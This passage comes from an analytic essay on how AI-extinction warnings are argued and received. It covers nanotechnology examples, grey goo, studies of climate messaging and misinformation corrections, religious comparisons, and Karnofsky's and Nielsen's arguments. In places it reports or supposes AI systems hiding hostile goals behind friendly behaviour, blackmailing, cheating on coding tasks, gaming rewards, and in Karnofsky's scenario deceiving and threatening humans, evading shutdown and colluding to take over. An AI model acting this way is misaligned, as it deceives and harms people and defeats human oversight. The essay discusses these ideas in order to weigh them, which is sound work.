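An example can also damage a speaker's credibility years later. In *On deference and Yudkowsky's AI risk estimates*, Garfinkel (2022) warned readers against giving special weight to Yudkowsky's near-certainty that AI would kill everyone. His first piece of evidence was Yudkowsky's forecast that transformative nanotechnology would arrive by 2010. At the time, Yudkowsky expected this technology to cause human extinction by default. Garfinkel understood this to be a large part of why Yudkowsky founded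 his institute, which at first aimed to build a superintelligence in time to deal with the danger.

Garfinkel acknowledged that his examples were cherry-picked and that Yudkowsky had been only about twenty at the time. One commenter still compared using them to digging up somebody's high-school essays, and noted that Yudkowsky tells readers on his website to treat anything from 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name. Garfinkel answered that few people of that age conclude that a technology will probably kill everyone within a decade and then found an organisation to stop it. He also thought the old prediction was strikingly similar to the one Yudkowsky was now making about AI.

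Another participant said that disowning a forecast doesn't remove it from a person's record. The first commenter replied that people who visibly learn from a mistake deserve more trust than people who would make it again. Garfinkel wasn't sure that Yudkowsky had learned from this mistake, and the first commenter cited a passage where Yudkowsky teases "a certain teenaged futurist" for predicting "nanowar, before 2015" without giving any probabilities.

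The AI researcher Richard Ngo made the best defence when he wrote that people with cleaner records have mostly never made any big claims, and that in a new field "a mixed track record is the price of entry". Applied to the example above, his point is that careful pioneers often make such errors. If they make them 30% of the time instead of 10%, the listener's trust should fall from 70% to 58%, not to 32%. His defence seems fair for a bold forecast about a technology nobody has built, but it is a poor excuse for an invented technical term, since checking whether a phrase exists takes no special courage or foresight.

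Ngo also doubted that it mattered much if Yudkowsky was twice as confident as he should be, because most funding decisions would come out the same. Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, disagreed. He argued that someone who is 99.99% sure that AI will kill everyone should think that preventing extinction from a pandemic matters in only one future out of 10,000, while someone who puts the risk from AI below 50% should discount that work by less than half. The value of the work therefore varies several thousandfold, depending on whose estimate a funder trusts.

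Garfinkel himself estimated a low-to-mid single-digit percentage chance of an AI catastrophe this century, which he considered extremely high. Like leplen, he was still worried about AI and questioned only how far to trust one of the people warning about it.

### Grey goo

Drexler's reputation suffered from a scenario he described in *Engines of Creation*, in which replicators escape control and consume the living world. People came to call it grey goo. In *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler (2004) explained that he had feared the public would be too taken with the benefits of nanotechnology, such as curing cancer, to think about its dangers. He expected the worst case to cause some discomfort, but didn't expect swarms of "nanobugs" to become what most people pictured when they thought about the field.

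Novelists helped spread the idea. Michael Crichton based *Prey* (2002) on it, with swarms of flying robots that infect people and melt them, as University of Toronto Magazine recounts. By then, "nanotechnology" also covered a great deal of ordinary research. Physics World's *The future of nanotechnology* gives examples such as better lasers and drug delivery. Scientists in these areas did not want to explain to the public why their work would not consume the planet.

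Drexler blamed the "false scientific denials of the original concepts" on their efforts to distance themselves from grey goo. Smalley's last letter to him in 2003 suggests that fear of grey goo had become part of the scientific argument. After several pages about chemistry, Smalley wrote, "You and people around you have scared our children." By 2004 *The Economist* was calling Drexler "Nanotechnology's unhappy father".

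In June of that year, Drexler and Chris Phoenix published a paper arguing that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines, so nobody would have a reason to do the difficult work of building a runaway one. They did not say that such a machine was physically impossible. In ScienceBlog's *Nanotechnology pioneer slays grey goo myth*, Phoenix said that a more serious danger was the mass production of new weapons, which could lead to an arms race or a war. Drexler complained that one Australian newspaper muddled the correction, reporting him as saying there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and, two sentences later, as warning about weapons.

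When people asked what he would do differently, he said he would still have described the risks, but with a less catchy name. He suggested "deliberately engineered dangerous self-replication", which would have attracted less attention. He would also have started talking sooner about a desktop factory with a fan and small rubber feet.

His account deserves some caution, because a scientist whose proposal has met technical objections has an obvious motive to blame a slogan. Smalley's doubts about the chemistry did not depend on grey goo. But the image spread so widely that scientists with careers to protect had to respond to it, and the easiest way to calm the public was to say that the whole idea was impossible.

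### Glaciers and tornadoes

One warning about climate change contained a bad example. In 2007 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, said that Himalayan glaciers were very likely to disappear by 2035. The date came from a campaign group's report, which relied on a magazine interview. When an Indian government paper questioned how fast the glaciers were retreating, the IPCC's chairman, Rajendra Pachauri, dismissed it as "voodoo science". In January 2010 the IPCC admitted that the estimate was poorly substantiated.

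The error changed American opinion surprisingly little. In June 2010 the Stanford psychologist Jon Krosnick found that around 70% of Americans trusted environmental scientists at least moderately, about the same as in the previous two years. Only 13% had both heard of mistakes in the IPCC's reports and taken them as a reason not to trust climate scientists.

Leiserowitz and colleagues (2013) found that trust fell by about eight points between late 2008 and the beginning of 2010. But their second survey finished just before the glacier error became major news, so the error can't explain the fall. They studied Climategate, a leak of climate scientists' emails in November 2009. It reduced trust mainly among people with strongly individualistic or conservative views, many of whom were probably already inclined to distrust the scientists.

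The glacier case is reassuring for anyone with a large body of solid work. The IPCC was like the speaker whom listeners already considered 95% likely to be careful, and few people had heard about its mistake. A blogger who introduces strangers to AI risk with a story about nanobots has neither advantage.

Studies of tornado warnings also have mixed results. Simmons and Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found more deaths and injuries in areas where a higher share of warnings were false alarms. Deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher. But in a survey of 4,162 people in the southeastern United States, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that the actual false-alarm rate in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter. Residents' guesses about the rate were unrelated to the actual figure.

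People can hardly punish a forecaster for errors they haven't noticed. Tornado forecasters have few opponents who keep lists of their mistakes, but a well-known advocate usually has several. The tornado comparison fits Yudkowsky's 1999 forecast better than the nanobot example, because a false alarm is a predicted event that didn't happen, and nobody can observe an illustrative scenario failing that way.

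### Warnings that are too frightening

A warning might also backfire even if it contains no errors. Feinberg and Willer (2011) argued in *Apocalypse Soon?* that dire messages about climate change threaten people's belief that the world is fair and orderly, and that some people protect this belief by doubting the science. In their first experiment, 97 students read a news article about global warming (Blackman, 2011). Half of the articles ended with apocalyptic consequences and half with possible solutions (Association for Psychological Science, *Global warming warnings can backfire*). Students who strongly believed in a just world became more sceptical after the apocalyptic ending, while the hopeful ending reduced scepticism regardless of how strongly students believed in a just world.

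The second experiment had just 45 participants. According to Scientific American's *Why dire climate warnings boost skepticism*, they unscrambled sentences that either supported or undermined the idea that justice prevails, which was meant to strengthen or weaken their belief in it.

These are small samples for such a specific claim, and Feinberg and Willer came to think so too. Willer, Abeles and colleagues (2021), in *The Effects of Dire and Solvable Messages on Belief in Climate Change*, called the original studies underpowered and proposed replications with 6,860 people. Other research gives little support to a general rule that frightening messages backfire:

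| Study | Participants | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feinberg and Willer (2011), first experiment | 97 students | Dire ending increased scepticism among strong believers in a just world |
| 63-country megastudy (2024) | 59,000 | Dire messages increased willingness to share climate information by 12% |
| Megastudy of the most-cited climate messages | 13,544 Americans | Six of ten messages shifted several attitudes, by 1 to 4 percentage points |

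The figures for the 63 countries come from Anthropocene Magazine's *The first megastudy of climate messages hints at what motivates different audiences* (2024). Two of the researchers also concluded, in a passage that Resilience quotes, that gloomy messages can "induce helplessness" and discourage people from acting themselves. In *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues found that the messages' effects differed little between political parties, which counts against the idea that a message helps with one audience but backfires with another. None of their messages increased donations.

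Fear doesn't reliably help, either. In *Emotional Appeals, Climate Change, and Young Adults*, Skurka, Romero-Canyas and colleagues repeated an experiment in which a threatening message had raised young people's sense of risk and their willingness to become activists. They could not reproduce either effect. So the evidence that apocalyptic content drives people away is weak. If mentioning nanobots backfires, it is more likely because listeners don't believe in them.

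### When a corrected claim keeps working

A refutation may also do less damage than a speaker fears, because people go on using information after they learn it is false. In an experiment by Johnson and Seifert (1994), people read about a warehouse fire. They first read that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, then that it had been empty. They remembered the correction but still mentioned the paint and gas when they explained the fire. Psychologists call this the continued influence effect. The effect was weaker when readers learned of another possible cause, such as arson.

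By analogy, listeners who learn that nanobots are impossible may still feel that an AI could kill everyone, because the nanobots once made it easy to picture. This would probably help the defender in *For FAI* only a little. Walter and Tukachinsky (2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the influence remaining after a correction was small on average, with a correlation of about 0.05. Listeners can also trust the speaker less even if the example still influences them.

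The best-known claim about failed corrections is the "backfire effect", the idea that correcting a false claim can make people believe it more strongly. Nyhan and Reifler (2010) gave people a mock news story suggesting that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion. Some also read a correction, which increased conservatives' belief that Iraq had the weapons. But Wood and Porter (2019) tested corrections on 52 issues, with more than 10,100 participants, and found no backfire effect on any of them.

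The backfire that leplen predicted would come from the example itself, whereas the backfire effect is supposed to come from the correction. Failed replications of the backfire effect are therefore not evidence that the nanotechnology example is safe. If anything, they count against using it, since they suggest that most listeners will believe a chemist who explains why the machines won't work.

Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections work better when they come from the source of the original claim. Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021) found that the public trusts researchers more when they criticise their own work and say how they will improve it. Suppose that careful speakers promptly admit an error like this 80% of the time and careless ones 20%. An admission should then raise the trust of the listener whose trust fell from 70% to 32% back up to 65%. So a speaker whose nanobot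 example has just been refuted would regain most of the lost trust by saying the "oops" that Yudkowsky wanted from leplen.

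## Does comparing AI risk with religious apocalypse explain it or discredit it?

A listener who distrusts a speaker may skip the argument about chemistry because it is quicker to say that the warning sounds like religion. The listener can point out that it features a being of vast power that will end the world or perfect it, and a few people who saw it coming. Scholars of religion make the same comparison without meaning to mock anyone, and people who worry about AI use religious images to explain the danger.

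### The promise of a new world

*Apocalyptic AI* (Geraci, 2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there in purified bodies. Geraci found all three in popular books about robotics and AI, especially those by Hans Moravec and Ray Kurzweil. Both men expected people to escape their slow, forgetful and mortal bodies by copying their minds into machines. In an interview with AI and Faith, Geraci said the resemblance was strongest to Protestant visions of history and salvation. For a 2010 book with the same main title, he also interviewed AI researchers and devotees of the online game *Second Life*.

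Sceptics have a ruder name for this hope, "the rapture of the nerds", after the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. But Moravec and Kurzweil promised eternal life, whereas the nanotechnology story ends with everyone dead. An extract from *Futures of Artificial Intelligence*, published by ThePrint, calls a story about the end of the world "eschatological", and "apocalyptic" only if a better world follows. By this definition, neither the nanotechnology story nor most Hollywood disaster films are apocalyptic.

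Yudkowsky's wider view does include a better world. In *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (Palladium, April 2026), Ben Landau-Taylor summarises that view as extermination by default, or a permanent utopia if researchers get the AI's goals exactly right on the first try. The utopia would replace the catastrophe rather than follow it. Christians who expect the Last Judgment can look forward to being on the right side of it, and the extract in ThePrint suggests that this makes the crisis feel less immediate to them. Someone who believes Yudkowsky expects to die with everyone else. So the comparison explains the appeal of Kurzweil's predictions better than that of Yudkowsky's.

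Other scholars have studied how such beliefs affect people. *Existential Hope and Existential Despair in AI Apocalypticism and Transhumanism* (2019) draws on the anthropologist Beth Singler's fieldwork among transhumanists and groups focused on superintelligence, and describes both hope and despair. In *Millennial Tendencies in Responses to Apocalyptic Threats* (2008), the sociologist James Hughes warned that expecting the end of the world can make people fatalistic, or too confident that a chosen few will save everyone. People can respond in a religious way to real dangers, and Hughes's chapter appeared in a book about global catastrophes that he and the other contributors took seriously.

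### Putting the Devil in place of the nanobots

The critic in *For FAI* who brought up God and the Devil was making a point about logic. Written out, the defender's argument goes like this:

1. A superintelligence might use X to kill everyone.
2. Nobody has shown that X is impossible.
3. Extinction would be so bad that humanity can't take the chance.
4. Therefore people should take precautions against AI.

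If X is "a pact with the Devil", the first three steps are no weaker. Nobody has proved that the Devil doesn't exist, and such a pact would be at least as frightening as nanobots. Anyone who finds that version silly has to either reject the original too or point to a relevant difference between the Devil and nanotechnology.

The second step is the weak one, because it is true of far too many things. Blaise Pascal's seventeenth-century wager has the same problem. He argued that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it sensible to live as if God exists. The usual reply is that people can imagine many gods, including some who punish people for choosing the wrong one.

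In the case of AI, one can equally imagine that a pause would doom humanity, because only a superintelligence could have stopped some other threat that nobody has disproved. Let p₁ be the probability that a pause prevents extinction, p₂ the probability that it causes extinction, L the loss and C the cost of pausing. The net benefit is

(p₁ − p₂) × L − C.

If the only support for either story is that nobody has refuted it, there is no reason to set p₁ higher than p₂, and only the cost remains. Suppose instead that evidence raises p₁ to 3 in 1,000 while p₂ stays at 1 in 1,000 (both figures are invented). For a population of eight billion, the difference amounts to 16 million lives in expectation. A small piece of evidence can therefore matter a great deal when the stakes are high, but some evidence is still needed.

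The defender's reply, that nanotechnology is likely to shape the future and God is not, was the right kind, since it claims a difference between the two. But the only support the defender gave for the claim about nanotechnology was a willingness to bet on it, and a confident believer could offer the same bet on God. Better reasons were available:

| Reason offered | Would it work for the Devil? | What it supports |
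|---|---|---|
| The story is frightening and nobody has disproved it | Yes | Nothing in particular |
| The whole species is at stake | Yes | Precautions, once there is some evidence of danger |
| Living cells copy themselves | No | Self-copying machines roughly like cells |
| Physicists can model a molecular gear | No | A part that would work if someone could build it |
| A tool placed carbon pairs correctly in 184 of 197 attempts | No | The first steps of construction |
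| Companies are trying to build superintelligence | No | Concern about AI, whatever weapon it might use |

The fourth row comes from *Is Molecular Nanotechnology “Scientific”?*, which treats "No one has ever seen a non-biological nanomachine" as a surface-level generalisation that can't overrule precise physical models. Nobody has a comparable model of the Devil, so the substitution objection defeats the defender's original argument but not the case for nanotechnology. It threatens the case for worrying about AI even less, because the last row doesn't mention nanotechnology.

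The objection becomes stronger when a speaker attributes unlimited powers to the AI itself. Later in the *For FAI* thread, one commenter said the hard drive that writes femtotech was shorthand for some unforeseen discovery, and that a superintelligence seems "certain to find something overpowered somewhere". Another suggested that humans might be too stupid to have noticed something fundamental in physics that an arbitrarily powerful AI would find and exploit. Someone replied that theory and experiment agree on the electron's g-factor, a measure of its magnetism, to 12 or 13 digits, so any new quantum physics must involve even smaller effects. The second commenter still thought there could be phenomena that appear only under conditions nobody has observed.

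A superintelligence might be able to act by means nobody can describe, but the same could be said of a god. A story that lets the AI do whatever the plot requires by such means treats it as an omnipotent being. A speaker can avoid this by keeping the AI within known physics, which already allows for engineered viruses and hacked power stations.

### "More theology than science"

Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make the most careful recent version of the religious comparison in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate human work, and they begin by acknowledging that their critics think the company's work will destroy the world. Their commercial interest is a reason to check their argument carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

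Barnett and his co-authors call Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments "theological" because the pair develop untestable theories about "nonexistent, idealized, ultrapowerful beings", support them with long chains of abstract reasoning, and explain their concepts through ambiguous allegories. The pair's conclusion is also an end-times one, in which humanity either solves the problem completely or dies. Barnett and his co-authors don't use "theological" to mean "false". They wouldn't call belief in a flat Earth theological, for example, because it starts from observation, however badly interpreted. They add that it would be unfair to dismiss Yudkowsky and Soares simply by calling them religious leaders.

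One can test this charge, like the nanotechnology argument, by asking whether each feature would also count against work that nearly everyone accepts. Safety engineers routinely analyse unbuilt reactors, and physicists use idealised objects such as frictionless surfaces. So reasoning about something nonexistent and idealised can't be a fault in itself, especially when several companies are trying to build it.

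Long chains of reasoning are normal in mathematics, but they are less reliable when each step is only probable. Five steps that are each 90% likely, given the ones before, have only a 59% chance of all being true. This is a good objection to near-certainty about extinction, though a 59% chance of extinction would still be alarming.

Allegories are mainly a problem of presentation. The LessWrong user S.K., who reposted the essay with replies between its paragraphs, called Yudkowsky's love of metaphors an unfortunate quirk that harms how people perceive his arguments but not their relevance to reality. Barnett and his co-authors cite a passage that compares AIs to young dragons. In the passage, it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once they are mature they will "nod and then roast you". The critics object that dragons don't exist, so nobody knows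 whether slow growth would make them safer. The passage doesn't need real dragons to show that slow growth is no protection if the danger appears only at the end, but it can't provide evidence that AI is like that.

The all-or-nothing conclusion is a better target for criticism. Yudkowsky and Soares say that engineers will get only one try, because every test has to take place before the AI is strong enough to win. Barnett and his co-authors expect a long period in which AIs can sometimes resist control but can't take over the world. They compare such an AI to Microsoft, which is hard to shut down but couldn't wipe out humanity, and they think people would use this period to find and fix problems. S.K. replied with *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario in which developers improve their AI one version at a time and fail to notice that it has stopped sharing their goals. The scenario shows how gradual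 improvement might fail, but it was an odd reply to people who had complained about fiction standing in for evidence.

### What would count against the warning?

Untestability would be the most damaging of the features that the theology charge attributes to AI risk arguments. A claim is untestable, or unfalsifiable, if it is compatible with every possible observation. "Christ will return" comes close if nobody gives a date, because no day that passes without a return refutes it.

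Even so, uneventful years can count against a prediction of this sort. Suppose a prophet's theory implies a 5% chance of the world ending each year. If the theory is right, the chance of getting through twenty years is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. A listener who first gave the theory a 50% chance of being right should give it 26% after twenty uneventful years. But Yudkowsky and Soares predict what will happen if somebody builds a superintelligence, and years in which nobody builds one don't test that prediction. To test it in advance, we need to know what the theory implies about weaker systems.

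Barnett and his co-authors think the theory most naturally implies that people would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which rarely if ever happens. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that companies train chatbots to sound friendly, so friendliness is poor evidence of what the AI wants. The critics compare this to suspecting that a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone.

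Both sides have a point, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that an AI is hiding hostile goals. A harmless AI behaves well in 99% of conversations, and a hostile one that is hiding its goals does so in 95%. After one friendly conversation, the probability of hostile goals should be

(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.99) = 0.096.

As Yudkowsky and Soares say, the listener has learned almost nothing from the conversation. But the disagreement is about the starting figure of 10%, and Barnett and his co-authors are right to ask what supports it. People eat the cookies because they know from experience that very few colleagues are poisoners, and nobody has that kind of experience with superintelligences.

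The critics also call the theory untestable while counting the absence of murderous plots against it. If that absence is evidence against the theory, then the theory is testable and doing badly. Their complaint makes more sense as an objection to how Yudkowsky and Soares respond to new evidence, which the critics say they have always claimed afterwards was compatible with their views. Some of the early predictions do make this easy. In 2007 Yudkowsky's institute suggested that an AI could be charismatic and could earn money over the internet. That has held up, but a chatbot with no charm or income would not have refuted it.

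The two sides disagree even about how to interpret existing evidence. In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares list six kinds of AI misbehaviour as signs of "alien drives", including blackmail, cheating on coding tasks, and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler". Barnett and his co-authors call all six distinctly human, pointing out that Hitler was a real person. S.K. countered with GPT-4o's obsession with spirals, which few humans share. Theories of alien drives and of human drives can both explain nearly any bad behaviour after it has happened. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents could easily become a seventh disputed example unless each side says in advance what it expects the next incident to look like.

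On the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the essay by Barnett and colleagues, one commenter pointed out that human-like drives would not be reassuring, because a single superintelligent human with selfish preferences would be dangerous too. Another argued that some failures may not appear until AIs are very capable, and that it is silly to answer a logical argument with "there's no empirical evidence". The second commenter's complaint is fair if the critic has ignored the logic. But a valid argument supports its conclusion only as far as its premises are supported, and a premise about how training shapes an AI's goals needs empirical evidence.

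A third commenter denied that Yudkowsky's institute deserved credit for predicting that AIs would exploit badly designed rewards. In 1998, before the institute existed, researchers trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle towards a goal. They rewarded it for approaching the goal but didn't punish it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. In 2004 a Lego robot that earned rewards for staying on a track learned to shuffle back and forth along one straight section. These cases weaken the institute's claim to special foresight. But they also show that a machine can learn something other than what its designers wanted, so at least one part of the worry has been testable for decades and experiments have confirmed it.

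### Prophecies that failed

Landau-Taylor's essay in Palladium is about a different similarity, the long record of failed predictions. He dates the first popular fear that technology would end civilisation to the aftermath of the First World War. In 1932 British politicians told Parliament that bombers would wipe out civilisation. After 1945 people feared nuclear explosions, then fallout, then nuclear winter, along with overpopulation and running out of resources. He thinks the public waits twenty or thirty years for each apocalypse, then loses interest without anyone admitting that it isn't coming.

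Nanotechnology has already drawn comparisons with religion. One participant in *For FAI*, who had been 27 when Drexler's *Engines of Creation* came out and was about to turn 54, wrote that nobody of that generation had seen medicine overtake ageing, as Drexler had speculated they might. Yet many people who planned to have their bodies frozen were still relying on nanotechnology to revive them, which the participant called "an apocalyptic religious belief". The belief was about rescue rather than doom, and it had a rough date, which most religious beliefs lack.

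A record like this is a reason for caution, but it is biased, because a correct prediction of human extinction would leave nobody to count it. Some predictions also failed because people acted on the warnings. Landau-Taylor mentions that industry replaced the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer and that rich countries made factories clean up their waste. He presents these as problems that industrial society could solve, but governments had to be alarmed enough to require the solutions.

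He doesn't claim that the record settles anything about AI, and says each prediction needs to be judged on its technical merits. The history of cosmology shows why. Georges Lemaître, who proposed in 1931 that the universe began as a "primeval atom", was a Catholic priest, and some physicists thought his idea sounded suspiciously like Genesis. In 1965 astronomers reported a faint radiation coming from every direction in the sky, which the theory could explain but its main rival could not. Neither Lemaître's faith nor the idea's resemblance to scripture affected that measurement.

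The origin of a belief matters when a listener has no other evidence for judging it. If people have a strong appetite for stories about the end of the world, as Landau-Taylor argues, they would worry about AI even if the arguments were poor, so widespread worry is weak evidence of danger. Instead of citing how many people are worried, a speaker can present evidence about AI systems and ask listeners to examine it.

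Landau-Taylor's best point for this dispute is his argument that careful writers deserve some of the public's blame when their illustrative scenarios don't come true. These writers describe a catastrophe as a model, or as one way things might go, so nobody can prove them wrong. Activists and journalists then repeat the vivid story without the caveats. He thinks the public is partly justified in blaming the careful writers because they usually lend the popular version their authority. By that standard, someone who tells the nanobot story only as an illustration is still partly responsible when listeners take it as a prophecy.

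### Demons, wishes and Moloch

People who worry about AI use religious language too, not just their opponents. In 2014 Elon Musk told an audience at MIT that "with artificial intelligence we are summoning the demon". He compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon with his pentagram and holy water.

The image of AI as a summoned demon is a good way to explain that a power may be easier to call up than to command. But it also suggests that the AI will be malicious, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares expect an AI to kill people as a side effect of pursuing something else. A listener who pictures a demon may reasonably answer that computers don't hate anyone.

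Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics, chose a better story in *God & Golem, Inc.* (1964). In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a couple use a magic charm to wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener used the story to show that a machine may give people what they ask for rather than what they want. It can do this without malice, much as the simulated bicycle did.

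In *Meditations on Moloch* (2014), Scott Alexander used Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, as a name for situations in which competition forces everyone to give up something they value. One example would be an AI company that cuts back on safety because its rivals have.

A chemist can't refute the demon, the monkey's paw or the god as they might the nanotechnology story, because no listener takes these images as claims about what exists. But the images explain only how an AI might come to do harm, not how a computer program could kill anyone, which is the question people used nanobots to answer. They also make it easier for critics to say that the whole subject is a religion.

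### Amodei's warning about "doomerism"

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, is worried about AI but dislikes religious language about it. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published on 26 January 2026, he urged readers to avoid "doomerism", by which he meant the belief that doom is inevitable and, more generally, "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended the essay more for its remedies than its warnings.

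His complaint is partly about persuasion. He had the impression that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, often through sensational social media accounts. They used off-putting language reminiscent of religion or science fiction, and demanded extreme action without the evidence to justify it. He thought a backlash was inevitable, and that by 2025 and 2026 many political decisions were driven by AI's opportunities rather than its risks.

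Amodei, who agrees that the danger is serious, claims here that religious language backfired, but he offers this as an impression. The Blue Rose poll of March 2026 doesn't suggest that the public had stopped worrying. Politicians may have turned their attention to AI's opportunities because of money or competition with China, whatever language campaigners used. Amodei also groups the language with the extreme demands, and either alone could have put people off.

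The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, accused Amodei of trying to look like the sensible middle while "striking down anyone who speaks too plainly". That is a real danger, because Amodei's label "quasi-religious" could describe someone who ignores evidence or someone who has weighed it and reached a conclusion that sounds extreme. The label is useful only if he and his readers can tell these people apart, which requires looking at their arguments.

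### When the listener believes in God

Both the critic and the defender in *For FAI* assumed that the Devil was an obviously absurd substitute for nanotechnology. Many listeners would disagree. A Christian may well think that God is more likely than a nanofactory to shape the future. The defender's claim that there are compelling reasons to think otherwise would then start an argument about religion before the one about AI risk was finished.

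Religious writers also use the comparison to discredit AI risk. Mind Matters' *AI as an Emergent Religion* (2019) reports on a book by Mike Keas, a lecturer at Biola, a Christian university. It groups superintelligent AI with superintelligent aliens as a "mythical being" that has supposedly been about to arrive for most of a century. The complaint is presumably that AI risk resembles a false religion, rather than religion in general. Atheists and Christians might therefore both reject a warning that sounds religious, though for opposite reasons.

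Church leaders have nevertheless taken AI seriously. Pope Leo XIV told the cardinals in May 2025 that he had chosen his name partly because of AI. Leo XIII had responded to the first industrial revolution, and Leo XIV thought AI posed new challenges to human dignity, justice and labour. *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a Vatican note on AI published a few months earlier, describes autonomous weapons as an "existential risk" that could threaten the survival of whole regions or of humanity, and separately warns against treating AI as a substitute for God.

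The Vatican raised the threat to humanity's survival through a discussion of weapons, without invoking nanobots. It reserved its religious language for warning against the temptation to worship AI. A speaker addressing a Catholic audience can therefore raise the danger in a respectable way, without relying on speculative technology or casting the AI as a demon.

It is harder to say how well this would work. Engagious divided its focus groups by sex and politics, not by religion, and none of the message tests described earlier compared religious wording with a secular version of the same warning. Such a test would need separate results for believers and non-believers, because a comparison to a demon might frighten one group and amuse the other, and the average would hide both reactions.

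## What do writers use instead, and does it avoid the problem?

Someone who gives up the nanotechnology example still has to explain how a computer program could kill anyone. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, gave three reasons this is hard to do well, which he called persuasion paradoxes. He takes the risk seriously but wrote the piece as an imaginary interview because he thought an ordinary essay would suggest more confidence than the subject allows.

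### Three persuasion paradoxes

The most direct way to show that something could wipe out humanity is to describe in convincing detail how it would happen, but a detailed enough description is a set of instructions. Nielsen gives the example of a cheap recipe for an antimatter bomb that almost anyone could follow, which would prove the danger but also create it. He heard an AI investor complain that "doomers" never describe convincingly how things will go bad. He understood the complaint, but thought people should be glad of the vagueness and preserve it.

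His second paradox is that a strong enough warning tends to prevent what it predicts. If someone around 1940 had published a convincing argument that nuclear weapons would set the atmosphere on fire, governments would have been much less likely to build them. Preventing a disaster is good for humanity but awkward for the person who warned of it, because afterwards it can look as if the disaster was never going to happen.

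The third paradox is that if a human can describe a route to extinction in detail, following it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. I find this paradox weaker than the other two, because people can often name a feat they couldn't perform, such as breaking into a well-defended bank's computers. A superintelligence could also follow any route that humans could, so such a route still shows the least it could do. But the listener may then ask why the speaker worries about AI rather than people.

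The paradoxes affect different examples differently. A description of an engineered virus detailed enough to satisfy a virologist might also help a murderer. A commenter on *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* faced this difficulty and wouldn't say which bacteria he had in mind. Rigged elections are safer to describe, but humans already rig them, and it isn't obvious how they would lead to extinction.

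Nanotechnology is a surprisingly good example by comparison. Drexler published hundreds of pages of detail, but nobody can use them to hurt anyone because nobody can build the machines. I suspect this is part of why careful writers like the example, though I haven't seen one say so. But chemists doubt the example because the machines can't be built.

### Hundreds of millions of ordinary minds

leplen thought an AI could take power by familiar means. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of GiveWell and Open Philanthropy, worked out a much fuller version of this idea in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). He briefly recapped the usual argument about superintelligence and advanced weapons, then argued that AIs no cleverer than humans could also win if there were enough of them.

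The argument depends on AI being much more expensive to train than to run. When training ends, the developer still has the computers, and can use them to run copies of the finished system. If training takes T calculations and one copy uses R calculations a year, the same amount of computing can run

N = T / R

copies for a year. Suppose, for illustration, that training takes 10³⁰ calculations and each copy uses 10¹⁴ a second. A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so R is 3.2 × 10²¹ and N is about 300 million. Karnofsky took his estimates from a report by Ajeya Cotra, assumed that the first such AI would arrive around 2036, and got several hundred million copies. That is more than a hundred times the personnel of the US armed forces, including reserves, and 5% to 10% of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

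The AIs would get around their lack of bodies by recruiting human allies through deception, threats or honest offers of better treatment later. The allies would rent servers and buy property where the AIs could work without anyone shutting them down. Karnofsky asks readers to imagine a huge and growing population of skilled humans on another planet who are trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet. Most people would find that alarming, even though the attackers are not physically on Earth.

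A materials scientist would find little to object to here, since fraud, blackmail and hacking all exist. The argument also doesn't depend much on the exact number of copies. If Karnofsky's estimate is ten times too high, the AIs still outnumber the US armed forces by more than ten to one.

But Karnofsky has moved the speculation to another part of the story. He asks readers to suppose that "for some weird reason" people keep building AIs that cooperate with each other to overthrow humanity, and leaves the reasons for later posts. A critic can reply that AIs from rival companies might not cooperate, or that some would report the plot. Karnofsky answers that a balance of power between companies won't help if the AIs work together against humans. That is true, but it assumes the cooperation that the critic doubts. His AIs may also develop bioweapons and other advanced weapons in the final stage,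 so some speculative science remains, though he clearly labels the examples in his appendix as speculative.

### Warnings that name no method

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a 22-word warning. The signatories, who included leading AI researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. People who disagree completely about nanotechnology could all sign the warning. It contains nothing that a chemist could refute or that anyone could misuse.

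That July, 70% of American voters endorsed nearly the same claim, so a sentence like this can win broad agreement. But it depends on readers trusting the signatories, and expert opinion was the weakest argument in the AI Impacts polls. It also doesn't answer the question about the computer program.

A warning can sound melodramatic even when it leaves out the method. In a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for a medical journal's website, Euan Lawson (2025) wrote that he almost blushed to write down the book's simple message because it seemed so melodramatic. That message, which is also the book's title, contains no nanobots or other weapons, so for some readers the conclusion itself sounds like science fiction.

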